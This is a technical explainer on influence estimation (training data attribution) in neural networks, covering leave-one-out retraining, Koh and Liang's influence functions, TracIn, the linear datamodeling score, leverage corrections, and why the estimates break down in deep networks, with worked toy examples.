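# Influence estimation in deep learning: measuring how training examples affect a network's predictions

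## What influence is and how an estimate is tested

Influence estimation tries to determine how individual training examples affect a trained model's predictions. For a given output, such as the label a neural network puts on a photograph, it estimates which of the thousands or billions of training examples made that output more likely and which made it less likely. Researchers use these estimates to find wrong labels and poisoned data, choose better training sets, and identify the training examples behind facts that a language model repeats. The field is also called training data attribution or data valuation.

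Statisticians in the 1970s and 1980s were already studying how much a single unusual data point could shift a fitted line. Koh and Liang (2017) applied a tool from this research, the influence function, to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Much of the later work either refines that tool or tries to avoid the computation it requires.

### Training, gradients and checkpoints

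A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together go by the letter θ. GPT-2 small, an old language model that still serves as a test bed in this field, has about 124 million of them. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the network does on an example $z$ when its parameters are θ. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

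$$\hat\theta=\underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\;\frac{L(z_1,\theta)+L(z_2,\theta)+\dots+L(z_n,\theta)}{n}$$

In a toy example, the network has one parameter, θ, which is also its only prediction. The training examples are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on a number $v$ is $(\theta-v)^2$. The average loss is smallest when θ is the mean of the training examples, 3.

We can find that minimum from the derivative, 2(θ − 3), which is negative below 3 and positive above it. A network has one such derivative for every parameter, and the list of them is the gradient. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes small steps the opposite way, usually computing each step from a small random batch of examples. The second derivatives describe how the slope changes. The toy case has only one, which is 2. In a network with $p$ parameters they fill a $p \times p$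 table, the Hessian, which for GPT-2 small would have about 15 quadrillion entries. Nobody writes out a table that large, and researchers have put much work into methods that avoid it.

Engineers commonly save copies of a network's parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Checkpoints are also useful for influence estimation because they record how the parameters changed.

### Removing one example

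Take a query, meaning the test example or model output whose sources somebody wants to find. Train the network on all $n$ examples and note its loss on the query $q$. Then train again without example $i$, keeping everything else the same, and note the loss once more. The influence of example $i$ on the query is the difference:

$$I(i,q) = L(q,\hat\theta_{-i}) - L(q,\hat\theta)$$

The procedure is leave-one-out retraining, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) defines influence with the same sign. Positive influence means that removing the example raises the loss, so the example helped, and negative influence means that it hurt. The rest of this report uses this convention, even for methods originally defined with the opposite sign. Koh and Liang, for instance, score the effect of giving an example slightly more weight, so a helpful example gets a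 negative score, and multiplying that score by −1/n gives an estimate of influence as defined here. "Helped" means only that the example lowered the loss on this query. If the query is a false statement that a language model produced, the examples that helped are the ones that made that statement more likely.

In the toy case, suppose the query is the number 2. The full model predicts 3 and has a loss of 1. Removing the 6 lowers the prediction to 1.5 and the loss to 0.25, so the 6 has an influence of −0.75. Removing the 1 raises both the prediction and the loss to 4, so the 1 has an influence of +3. The training example 2 is identical to the query but has an influence of only +1.25, so even with three data points and one parameter, the example most similar to the query is not necessarily the most influential.

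Measuring influence directly from the definition usually takes too much computation. *LoRIF*, a 2026 paper on an estimator that compares compressed gradients, uses a training set of 232,585 blocks of Wikipedia text, which is small by current standards. Leave-one-out retraining for every block would take 232,586 training runs, including one on the full set. If each run took an hour, to pick a round figure, one machine would need more than 26 years. Two runs on the same data also differ by chance, so each measurement needs repeating, and 50 repeats would bring the total to more than 1,300 years.

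### Removing a group, and taking credit in a single run

Many practical questions concern groups of examples, such as everything from one publisher or every copy of one passage. A group's influence is defined in the same way, as the change in loss when the whole group is removed and the model is retrained. It need not equal the sum of the members' individual influences. In the toy case, the 1 and the 2 have influences of +3 and +1.25, which add up to +4.25, but removing both leaves a model that predicts 6, and the loss rises by 15. Removing the 1 and the 6 lowers the loss by 1, although their influences add up to +2.25. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a group of related examples often has an effect larger than the sum of its members' effects. Nearly all estimators still add up individual scores. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of work, explicitly states the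 assumption that the effect of removing a set is roughly the sum of its leave-one-out effects.

If a training set holds ten copies of a passage, removing one changes almost nothing because the other nine remain. Each copy then has an influence near zero, though the ten together may matter a great deal. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) consider this a weakness of leave-one-out retraining, and propose examining the one training run that produced the model. In its ideal form, their method, TracIn, scores an example by summing the falls in the query's loss over the steps that used it. If each step uses one example, the scores of all the examples add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss.

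The two notions can disagree even about the sign. Suppose the toy model starts at θ = 0 and each training step moves it halfway towards the next example. If the order is 6, 2, 1, the first step moves the prediction from 0 to 3 and reduces the query's loss from 4 to 1, so the 6 gets a credit of +3, the largest of the three. If the order is 1, 2, 6, the last step moves the prediction from 1.25 to 3.625, and the 6 gets about −2.1. Both figures are correct measures of what the example did in a particular run, whereas leave-one-out influence concerns the model that would have existed without it. One can also combine the two approaches by removing the example but keeping the starting point and the order of the batches fixed.

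Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, are another definition of credit. An example's score is the average change from adding it to a subset of the other examples, with every subset size weighted equally. Computing the scores exactly would require training a model on each of the $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ training examples, so in practice researchers approximate them.

### Testing against retraining

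The most direct test of an estimator is to retrain the model without some examples and correlate the measured influences with the estimates. Koh and Liang did this with a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For one misclassified test image, they picked the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained without each in turn. This takes less work than testing every training image, but it can't reveal influential examples that the estimator wrongly scored near zero.

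*LoRIF* (2026) runs a more careful version of this test. It picks 50 examples at random before computing any scores, uses a reduced training set of 1,024 text sequences, and repeats everything with 50 random seeds, which took 2,550 training runs of GPT-2 small. Results are measured by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.40 over 487 queries for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method that also compresses gradients. The measured influences are themselves noisy, so it is hard to say how much of the shortfall is due to the estimators. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) warns that getting a stable measurement of one removal's effect may take an extremely large number of runs.

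A good result on this test is evidence that a method accurately predicts what would have happened with different training data (counterfactual accuracy), but only for removals of single examples. The comparison also has to be with actual retraining. In *A Survey of Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that some papers instead correlate a fast approximation with a slower, more exact calculation of the same formula. Agreement between the two supports the approximation, but the formula may still mispredict the results of retraining.

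Because single removals are so faint, most recent work changes the data more drastically. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. One draws $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, each holding a fixed fraction of it (often half), and trains a model on each. The estimator's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores $\tau_i(q)$ of the examples in it. The LDS for the query is the rank correlation between actual outputs and predictions:

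$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau,q)=\rho\Big(\big\{f(q;\hat\theta_{S_j})\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i(q)\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

Here ρ is Spearman correlation and $f$ is an output that increases as the model does better on the query, such as the negative loss. Researchers usually report the average ρ over many queries. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 models give a stable result. The same models can be reused for every query and estimator. Some researchers also train several models on each subset to average out randomness, which multiplies the number of training runs.

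LDS is the best general test the field has, but it has some odd properties. It assumes that influences add, so even exact leave-one-out scores can get a middling LDS. In the toy case, those scores are +3, +1.25 and −0.75. Ranking the three models trained on a single number each by these scores gives an LDS of 0.5, because the scores put the model trained on 1 first, while the model trained on 2 predicts the query perfectly. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) observes that two quite different accounts of how examples combine can give the same individual scores, and therefore the same LDS. Rank correlation also ignores size, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the LDS. Yet a single wildly large score can distort the sums for every subset that contains that example.

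LDS tests scores against models retrained with the same procedure as the model under study, rather than against that model itself. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that LDS therefore evaluates how well scores describe the training procedure, and may be unfair to methods like TracIn that are designed to explain a single training run.

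A cruder check is to remove the examples that an estimator ranks highest or lowest and retrain once or a few times. *LoRIF* reports such removals for ten queries on the full Wikipedia set, measuring perplexity, which rises and falls with the loss. Removing the top-ranked 1% raised perplexity by 2.9, but this increase is hard to interpret alone because less data also meant fewer training steps. Removing the bottom-ranked 1% lowered perplexity by 0.7, which is stronger evidence for the ranking because fewer steps would probably have raised perplexity.

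### Testing without retraining

Retraining takes the computation that estimators are meant to avoid, so researchers have looked for tests whose correct answers are easier to obtain. One popular test checks whether an estimator can find deliberately mislabelled examples. Garima and colleagues trained an image classifier on correct data, took 10% of the training images, and switched each label to the wrong class to which the classifier gave the highest probability. They then trained on the altered data and ranked the examples by self-influence, the influence of an example on its own loss. A mislabelled image should rank high because nothing else in the training set supports its label, so the network would do much worse on that label without it. The test measures the share of mislabelled images that a person would find by checking a given fraction of the list from the top.

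This shows that a method is useful for cleaning data. It is weak evidence for anything else. The test uses only each example's score on itself and never touches the scores that connect training examples with other queries, which are the ones most people want. A method that simply sorted examples by their loss might catch many wrong labels and would have nothing to offer about any query. Deng and colleagues call the test's relevance to attribution questionable. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues give another reason for caution: with 10% of the labels flipped in a set of 1,000 examples, three of four estimators found the errors better than chance when applied to randomly initialised networks that had never trained at all. (Those networks gave an LDS above zero too, so "better than chance" is a low bar on either test.)

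Another test is retrieval. The query is a fact, the training set contains passages known to state it, and the estimator passes if it ranks those passages near the top. The test is attractive for large language models because it requires no retraining. The usual baseline is BM25, a standard keyword-matching score, and according to Deng and colleagues, influence estimates often do worse than BM25. Part of the reason is that queries and passages in the standard data sets share many words.

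Retrieval tests count the passages that state a fact as the right answers, but those passages may not be the ones that influenced the model. A model can learn a fact from text that never states it, or may have known it already. Deng and colleagues recount an experiment in which Park and colleagues removed the passages that their own estimator, TRAK, ranked highest, and retrained the model. Its performance fell further than when they removed the passages that stated the facts. Relevance and influence seem to match more closely in newer language models, but they still differ. On a model with 7 billion parameters, *LoRIF* compares LoGRA with a method that only matches the network's internal representations of two texts. A language model acting as judge rated the matching method's retrievals as more relevant, at 2.83 against 2.49 on a five-point scale. But LoGRA's retrievals did more to raise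 the probability of the query's answer when the model was trained on them for one extra step, scoring 0.546 against 0.144. Retrieval tests show whether a method finds related text, which a keyword search can do without using the model.

### What an estimate costs

Papers often report a single running time, which does not show an estimator's four separate requirements. The estimator may need changes to training, from saving extra checkpoints to using a different training procedure. If it needs a different procedure, it cannot be used on a model that someone else has already trained. It may also need storage and one-off preparation, such as computing a gradient for every training example. Finally, each new query takes further computation.

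Reducing one of these can increase another. Even leave-one-out retraining takes little compute per query if all the retrained models are kept, since a new query then needs only one pass through each. For GPT-2 small and the Wikipedia set, that would mean storing well over 100 terabytes of parameters. On Apertus-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, LoGRA takes 180 hours to prepare and about 18 minutes to answer a batch of 1,000 queries. LoRIF in its more accurate setting takes 200 hours and about 14 minutes, so its total running time is lower only after 295 batches.

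## The influence function of Koh and Liang

Leave-one-out retraining measures an example's influence by deleting it and training the model again. An influence function estimates the same effect without retraining. It uses calculus to compute, from the trained parameters, how the model would respond if the example counted very slightly less than the others, then extrapolates linearly to full removal.

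### Deleted observations and reduced weights

The jackknife is an old statistical method for judging how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. It leaves out one observation, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this for every observation. In *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Jaeckel (1972) pointed out that leaving out an observation amounts to giving it a weight of zero, and proposed lowering the weight by a tiny amount instead. For an estimate with one parameter, the estimate changes as the observation's weight rises at a rate equal to minus the derivative of that observation's loss, divided by the average second derivative of the loss over all observations. Koh and Liang's formula has the same form for many parameters, with a gradient in place of the first derivative and a Hessian in place of the second.

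Jaeckel wanted variances. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, wanted to find the individual observations on which a fitted model depended most. Refitting without each of $n$ observations seems to require $n+1$ regressions, but in linear regression an algebraic identity gives every deletion from the full fit alone. If $x_i$ holds the inputs of observation $i$, $X$ stacks the inputs of all the observations, and $r_i$ is the residual (the actual value minus the fitted one), deleting the observation changes the coefficients $\hat\beta$ by exactly

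$$\hat\beta_{-i}-\hat\beta=-\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,r_i}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}x_i$$

Statisticians call $h_i$ the leverage of the observation. It lies between 0 and 1, depends only on the inputs, and is high when those inputs are unusual. Cook combined the residual and the leverage into a single measure, now called Cook's distance. In a data set of yearly employment figures from 1947 to 1962, the year 1956 had the most extreme residual (after adjusting for leverage) and 1962 had the highest leverage, but deleting 1951 changed the fit most. Someone who checked separately for outliers and for unusual inputs would have missed the influence of 1951.

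### Deriving the formula

Cook's identity is exact, but it works only for linear regression. The small change in weight works for any model that minimises a smooth loss. Following Koh and Liang, write $R(\theta)$ for the average training loss and give example $z_i$ a little extra weight ε:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon=\arg\min_\theta\; R(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z_i,\theta)$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

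$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

This holds for every small ε, which means that the left-hand side doesn't change as ε changes, and its derivative with respect to ε is zero too:

$$\big[\nabla^2R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\nabla^2L(z_i,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)\big]\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

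At ε = 0 the second term in the bracket disappears, and the first is the Hessian $H$ at the trained parameters. Solving for the derivative gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average loss, so removing one corresponds to ε = −1/n. Multiplying the derivative by −1/n gives the estimated change in the parameters, $\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$. By the chain rule, the change in the query's loss is approximately the query's gradient times the change in the parameters:

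$$I(i,q)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and that training has reached the exact minimum. It also assumes that the average loss curves upwards in every direction (strict convexity), so there is only one minimum and $H$ has an inverse.

Koh and Liang reduce computation by first multiplying the inverse Hessian by the query's gradient, using conjugate gradients or a faster random-sampling method that never writes out the Hessian. Each training example then needs only its own gradient and one dot product. The formula also covers replacing an example with an altered version, such as the same email with the opposite label. This is a removal plus an addition, so the estimated rise in the query's loss is the old version's influence minus the new version's.

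### What the residual and the inverse Hessian contribute

Logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, makes the parts of the formula visible. Let the labels $y$ be +1 or −1, and let the residual $r$ now be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The gradient of an example's loss is then $-r\,y\,x$, and the influence function becomes

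$$I(i,q)\approx\frac1n\;y_q\,y_i\;r_q\,r_i\;x_q^\top H^{-1}x_i$$

If the model gives a training image's label a probability of 99.9%, the residual is 0.001 and the image has almost no influence, however closely it resembles the query. An image that the model gets wrong can have a thousand times as much influence. Koh and Liang tested the effect of removing the training residual from the formula, using a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, a standard set of digit images. Without it, the formula gave high scores to many images whose influence should have been close to zero.

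The inverse Hessian accounts for how the other training examples limit the effect of one example on the parameters. If the average loss curves 100 times as sharply in one direction as in another, the same gradient moves the parameters only 1/100 as far in that direction, because the move would raise the loss on many other examples. An example therefore has more influence if its gradient points in a direction that the rest of the data hardly constrains.

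Without the inverse Hessian, the digit classifier's scores had the wrong signs as well as the wrong sizes. Pixel values are never negative, so the plain product $x_q^\top x_i$ can't be negative either. For a query image of a 7, every training 7 then appears helpful and every 1 harmful. With the inverse Hessian restored, many of the harmful images were 7s. The model treated these as very different from the query, and training on them made it less likely to classify the query as a 7, an effect that a search for the most similar images would not have found.

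### Two errors in a four-number example

Suppose a model estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a loss of half the squared error, $\frac12(\theta-v)^2$. The trained estimate is 4 and the Hessian is 1. The gradient of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing it will shift the estimate by −6/4 = −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2.

For a query at 2.5, the loss before the removal is 1.125 and the gradient is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. The influence function predicts a change in loss of 1.5 × (−1.5) = −2.25, which is impossible because the loss can't be negative. The true change is −1.0.

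Two separate errors produce this result. The first is that the formula predicts only three-quarters of the parameter's true shift from 4 to 2, because it uses the curvature of all four examples even though one has been removed. The removed example's curvature is the term that disappeared at ε = 0 in the derivation. Each number in a mean of four has a leverage of 1/4, so dividing the predicted shift by 1 − 1/4, as in Cook's identity, gives the true shift of exactly −2.

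The other error is in the query's loss. The formula follows the tangent to the loss curve at θ = 4 and ignores how the curve flattens as it descends. Computing the query's loss at the predicted parameters avoids this error. The table shows the predicted change in loss with and without each correction.

| Shift in the estimate | Loss follows the tangent | Loss computed at the new estimate |
|---|---|---|
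| From 4 to 2.5 (influence function) | −2.25 | −1.125 |
| From 4 to 2 (corrected for leverage) | −3.00 | −1.00 |

Correcting only the leverage makes the loss prediction less accurate here, because the two errors had partly cancelled. If the query is another 10, the errors add up instead. Removing the training 10 raises the query's loss by 14, but the influence function predicts 9. A convex curve never lies below its tangent, so following the tangent predicts too low a loss. Ignoring leverage makes the predicted shift too small. Both errors therefore make the predicted change too small when the removal raises the loss, and they offset each other when it lowers the loss.

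### Correcting for leverage

With thousands of examples and a handful of parameters, leverage hardly matters. In ordinary linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so their average is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. At a leverage of 0.01, the correction increases the shift by about 1%. At 0.5 it doubles the shift, and at 0.9 it multiplies it by ten.

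Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, put the missing factor back by dividing each example's estimated parameter shift by $1-h_i$. In logistic regression the leverage becomes

$$h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top(nH)^{-1}x_i$$

where $p_i$ is the model's predicted probability. This takes one more product with an inverse Hessian that the method needs anyway. The result equals a single Newton step, which uses the gradient and the Hessian of the remaining data to jump towards their minimum. For a quadratic loss like the one in the four-number example, a Newton step lands exactly on the retrained model.

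A Newton step for a whole group is more accurate still, but every new group needs a new Hessian inverse. Rescaled influence functions instead add up the single-example steps, so one set of scores works for any group. The methods were compared on five classification tasks involving photographs, emails and sound recordings, each with logistic regression on features fixed in advance. Each test removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, either at random or in related groups, and retrained the model. The rescaled estimates were close to the measured effects in nearly every case, whereas ordinary influence functions usually underestimated them.

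On one task, with 1,800 images of dogs and fish and 2,048 features per image, ordinary influence functions became accurate only under strong regularisation. This penalty on large parameters adds curvature and so reduces every example's leverage. A further test added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training set. Ordinary influence functions underestimated the effect of removing the copy, and the rescaled version came much closer. This error matters in practice because an example planted to change one prediction is the kind an auditor most wants to find. However, all these experiments used logistic regression, and the rescaled version still requires inverting a Hessian, which is the main difficulty in a large network.

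### Removing groups

The missing factor may not matter when we only want to rank the examples. If all examples have about the same leverage, the correction multiplies every score by about the same number and leaves the order unchanged. Rubinstein and Hopkins offer this as an explanation for a puzzle that *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) left open.

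Koh and colleagues expected influence functions to fail on large groups, since the formula is meant for tiny changes to the training data. To try to make the predictions as bad as possible, they built about 1,700 groups on each of five data sets, mostly from examples that were alike or had influence in the same direction. Each group held between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They then retrained a logistic regression without each group. The predicted effects were often far from the actual effects in size, but the Spearman correlation between the two was between 0.89 and 0.99. The predictions were consistently too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example. This exception is consistent with the four-number example, where the two errors have opposite directions when the loss falls.

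The tangent error grows with the change in the model. Koh and colleagues found that it could add considerably to the error in test loss, and that computing the loss at the predicted parameters reduced that error. Rubinstein and Hopkins, who removed at most 5% of the data, saw little difference between the two calculations.

High correlations are not guaranteed. On photographs of cats and dogs, Rubinstein and Hopkins found that different ways of choosing the groups led to very different errors, and ordinary influence functions put the groups in the wrong order. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the predicted effect and the Newton step had opposite signs. They also showed that when identical copies of an example each have leverage $h$, the Newton step for removing $k$ copies equals the summed influence functions divided by $1-kh$. For ten copies with a leverage of 0.09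 each, this multiplies the sum by 10. Rescaled influence functions correct each copy separately and multiply the sum by only 1.1, so they don't solve the problem of duplicated data. The accuracy guarantee that Rubinstein and Hopkins prove for them assumes that different examples move the parameters in nearly unrelated directions.

Large random groups cause a different problem. Removing a random 20% of the data removes about 20% of the curvature in every direction, even if each example has negligible leverage. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) therefore multiplies the rescaled estimate by a further $n/(n-k)$, which is 1.25 in this case. In tests on synthetic data and film reviews, this brought the estimates for random removals much closer to the results of retraining.

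The same paper has the sharpest theory so far of how the errors scale. For logistic regression on normally distributed inputs, with $k$ random removals and $d$ parameters both much smaller than $\sqrt n$, the error of the Newton step scales as $kd/n^2$. The difference between the influence function and the Newton step is larger than this error by a factor of about $\sqrt{k/d}+\sqrt{d/k}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For one removal from a model with 100 parameters, the factor is about 10, so the influence function is clearly less accurate. When $k$ and $d$ are similar, the theory doesn't show which is more accurate.

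Another approach, from *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020), adds the interactions between the removed examples to the formula. For a logistic regression with half of MNIST removed, this improved the correlation with the results of retraining by more than 55%. The corrected score is no longer a sum of individual scores, which makes it harder to search for the most influential group. Neither the original formula nor the corrected one gave good estimates for deep networks.

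Koh and colleagues also applied the simple sum to groups that arise in practice. In one data set for judging whether two sentences agree, 380 paid workers had written 392,702 examples. The estimated influence of each worker's examples had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the effect of retraining without them. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict how influential those examples were, and the most prolific worker, with 35,000 examples, had a negative score. The model was a basic one with a test accuracy of 50.4%, so we can infer little from this about how those examples would affect a better model. But the result shows that influence estimates can be useful when only a rough ranking of a few hundred sources is needed.

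### The experiments of 2017

Koh and Liang compared their predictions with 500 retrained digit classifiers in the most favourable setting, a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters trained to convergence on 55,000 MNIST images. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the measured ones. This match is consistent with the later findings of underestimation, because with so many examples and some regularisation, most single images would have had low leverage.

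They then used influence functions to trace a fault with a known cause. The data described 20,000 diabetic patients, and the model predicted whether each would return to hospital within 30 days. Three of the 24 children under ten had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the other 21, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the retrained model misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was not clear from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature marking a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, the four children in the training set had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patients. The three who had returned had negative influence, and the fourth had positive influence.

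They also ran the wrong-label test on a spam data set of 4,147 emails, again with 10% of the labels flipped. Over 40 repetitions, checking emails in order of self-influence found the errors faster than checking those with the highest loss first, and much faster than checking at random. Setting the query equal to the training example in the logistic-regression formula shows why it can beat the loss:

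$$I(i,i)\approx\frac1n\,r_i^2\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$$

Like Cook's distance, this combines the size of the residual with how unusual the inputs are. The loss reflects only the residual.

Influence functions can also show that two models reach the same answer in different ways. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers of dogs and fish that both recognised a photograph of a fish. One was a support vector machine that compared images pixel by pixel, and its influential training examples had pixels similar to the photograph's. The other used features from a large pretrained network, and some of the training images that most helped it recognise the fish were of dogs. Koh and Liang also differentiated influence with respect to a training image's pixels, and showed that small changes to training data can alter a model's predictions.

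The remaining two tests broke the assumptions of the derivation. A support vector machine uses the hinge loss, which falls in a straight line to a sharp corner and then stays at zero. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner and doesn't exist at it, so the Hessian doesn't reflect how close an example lies to the corner. In telling 1s from 7s, plain influence functions greatly overestimated the effects of removing training examples. Koh and Liang kept the trained model but replaced the hinge with a slightly rounded version when computing influence. The predictions then correlated at 0.95 with the results of retraining on the original loss, and at 0.91 when the corner was much rounder. This is relevant to neural networks because many of them contain units with the same kind of corner.

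Koh and Liang checked their estimates against retraining for only one neural network, a convolutional network with just 2,616 parameters. They trained it on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 steps, and it had still not converged. The loss curved downward in some directions, so they added a damping term of 0.01 to the Hessian's diagonal. For the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence on a test image, predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

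This figure helped suggest that the method could work beyond convex models, but the test was narrow. Basu and colleagues point out that it covered only the most influential individual examples. After removing each image, Koh and Liang also continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of retraining from scratch. This tends to keep the new model close to the old one, where an approximation based on local curvature is most likely to be accurate.

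## Influence functions when a network is not at a minimum

Deep networks usually violate three assumptions behind the influence function: that the training loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that the Hessian there has an inverse.

### Where the derivation breaks

A network's loss has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on the initial parameters and the order of the batches. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) proves that the formula doesn't need a unique minimum. If the gradient is zero at the trained parameters and the Hessian is invertible, a slight change in one example's weight moves that point to a nearby one where the gradient is zero again, and the formula correctly describes the move. However, retraining from scratch may end at a different point.

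Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0, and two training examples with losses $(a+b-2)^2$ and $(a-2)^2$. Training on both examples ends at $a=2$, $b=0$. Without the second example, every pair with $a+b=2$ is a minimum. Gradient descent from the initial parameters then changes both equally and stops at $a=b=1$, whereas a model already at $a=2$, $b=0$ stays there. For a query with loss $(a-2)^2$, retraining from scratch without the second example raises the loss from 0 to 1, so the example's influence is +1. The influence function gives 0 because the example's gradient at the trained parameters is zero.

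Training may also end before a network reaches a minimum because engineers often stop it early, to save computation or to keep the network from fitting noise. If someone then removes an example and resumes training, the network changes partly because it trains for longer.

The third assumption fails because a large network's loss barely curves in most directions. The curvatures in the Hessian's main directions are its eigenvalues, and most of them lie near zero, so dividing by them is unstable. Some of the eigenvalues are also negative. Damping adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue, but λ must exceed the size of the most negative one to make them all positive. In a ResNet (a deep image-recognition network) that Schioppa and colleagues examined, the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while the regularisation used in training was around 0.0001. Damping of more than 5 would obscure most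 of the information in the Hessian.

### Tests on deeper networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how much this matters in practice. They began with Iris, a data set of 150 flowers, because a network for it can be small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. With one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between estimated and measured influence was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the estimates were also considerably worse for a network eight layers deep than for shallow ones. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue increased with depth, which they see as a partial explanation.

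They then returned to the small convolutional network that Koh and Liang had used. With weight decay, the estimates were good for the training images with the highest scores, but much worse for images around the 30th percentile. Even for the top images, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the query.

For larger networks, they measured the influence of the 40 top-ranked training images on the test image with the highest loss. The table shows the Spearman correlations for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Networks lower in the table are generally deeper.

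| Network | MNIST, weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the correlations fall with depth on both data sets. Weight decay helps less consistently than on Iris, since three of the five networks had higher correlations without it on CIFAR-10. The choice of test image mattered here too. For an image with a median loss, the correlation for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 was only 0.09 with weight decay.

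On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both queries tested. However, the measured influences were themselves unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more passes through the data without removing any photographs, the loss on one query fell by 0.68. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph.

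Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiments 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. Basu and colleagues had reported no significance tests, so their trends on Iris may partly reflect chance differences between networks. The repetition wasn't exact, because Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer and selected training examples by their loss instead of their estimated influence. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, only a small network for MNIST had a clear correlation, and even there the query's loss jumped sharply during retraining, a sign that the network had left its original minimum.

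### Five sources of disagreement

These tests show that estimates and retraining disagree, but not why. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, start from full retraining and change one thing at a time until they arrive at the influence function. This divides the disagreement into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the initial parameters (a cold start) and continuing from the trained ones (a warm start). It accounts for the whole error in the two-parameter example.
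2. The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters. In a direction with curvature $c$, damping multiplies the predicted movement by $c/(c+\lambda)$. With λ = 0.001, this changes little where $c$ is 0.1, but cuts the movement about a hundredfold where $c$ is 0.00001.
3. The non-convergence gap is the effect of further training. Suppose a model that estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 stops at 3 instead of 4. Continuing without the 3 takes the estimate to 4.33, but continuing with it would have taken the estimate to 4. Only a quarter of the change is due to the removal.
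4. The linearisation error comes from following a straight line instead of solving the reweighted problem, and exists even in convex models.
5. The solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product only approximately.

Bae and colleagues call the first three "gaps" because each is a difference between the correct answers to two questions. Only the last two are errors in estimating what the formula is meant to estimate.

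To measure the five parts, they trained each network and then repeated the training with one of 20 randomly chosen examples removed. The size of each part is the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training data. In logistic regression, all five were zero to three decimal places. For a ResNet trained on a tenth of MNIST, the three gaps were 4.4, 4.1 and 4.9, while the linearisation and solver errors were 0.001 and 0.002.

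The balance varied between networks. For AlexNet, another image classifier, nearly all the disagreement on MNIST came from the warm start. For the only language model tested, a small two-layer one, the gaps were 57.9, 30.8 and 61.7, and the two errors were 5.0 and 3.3. The gaps were still much larger, but the errors were no longer negligible.

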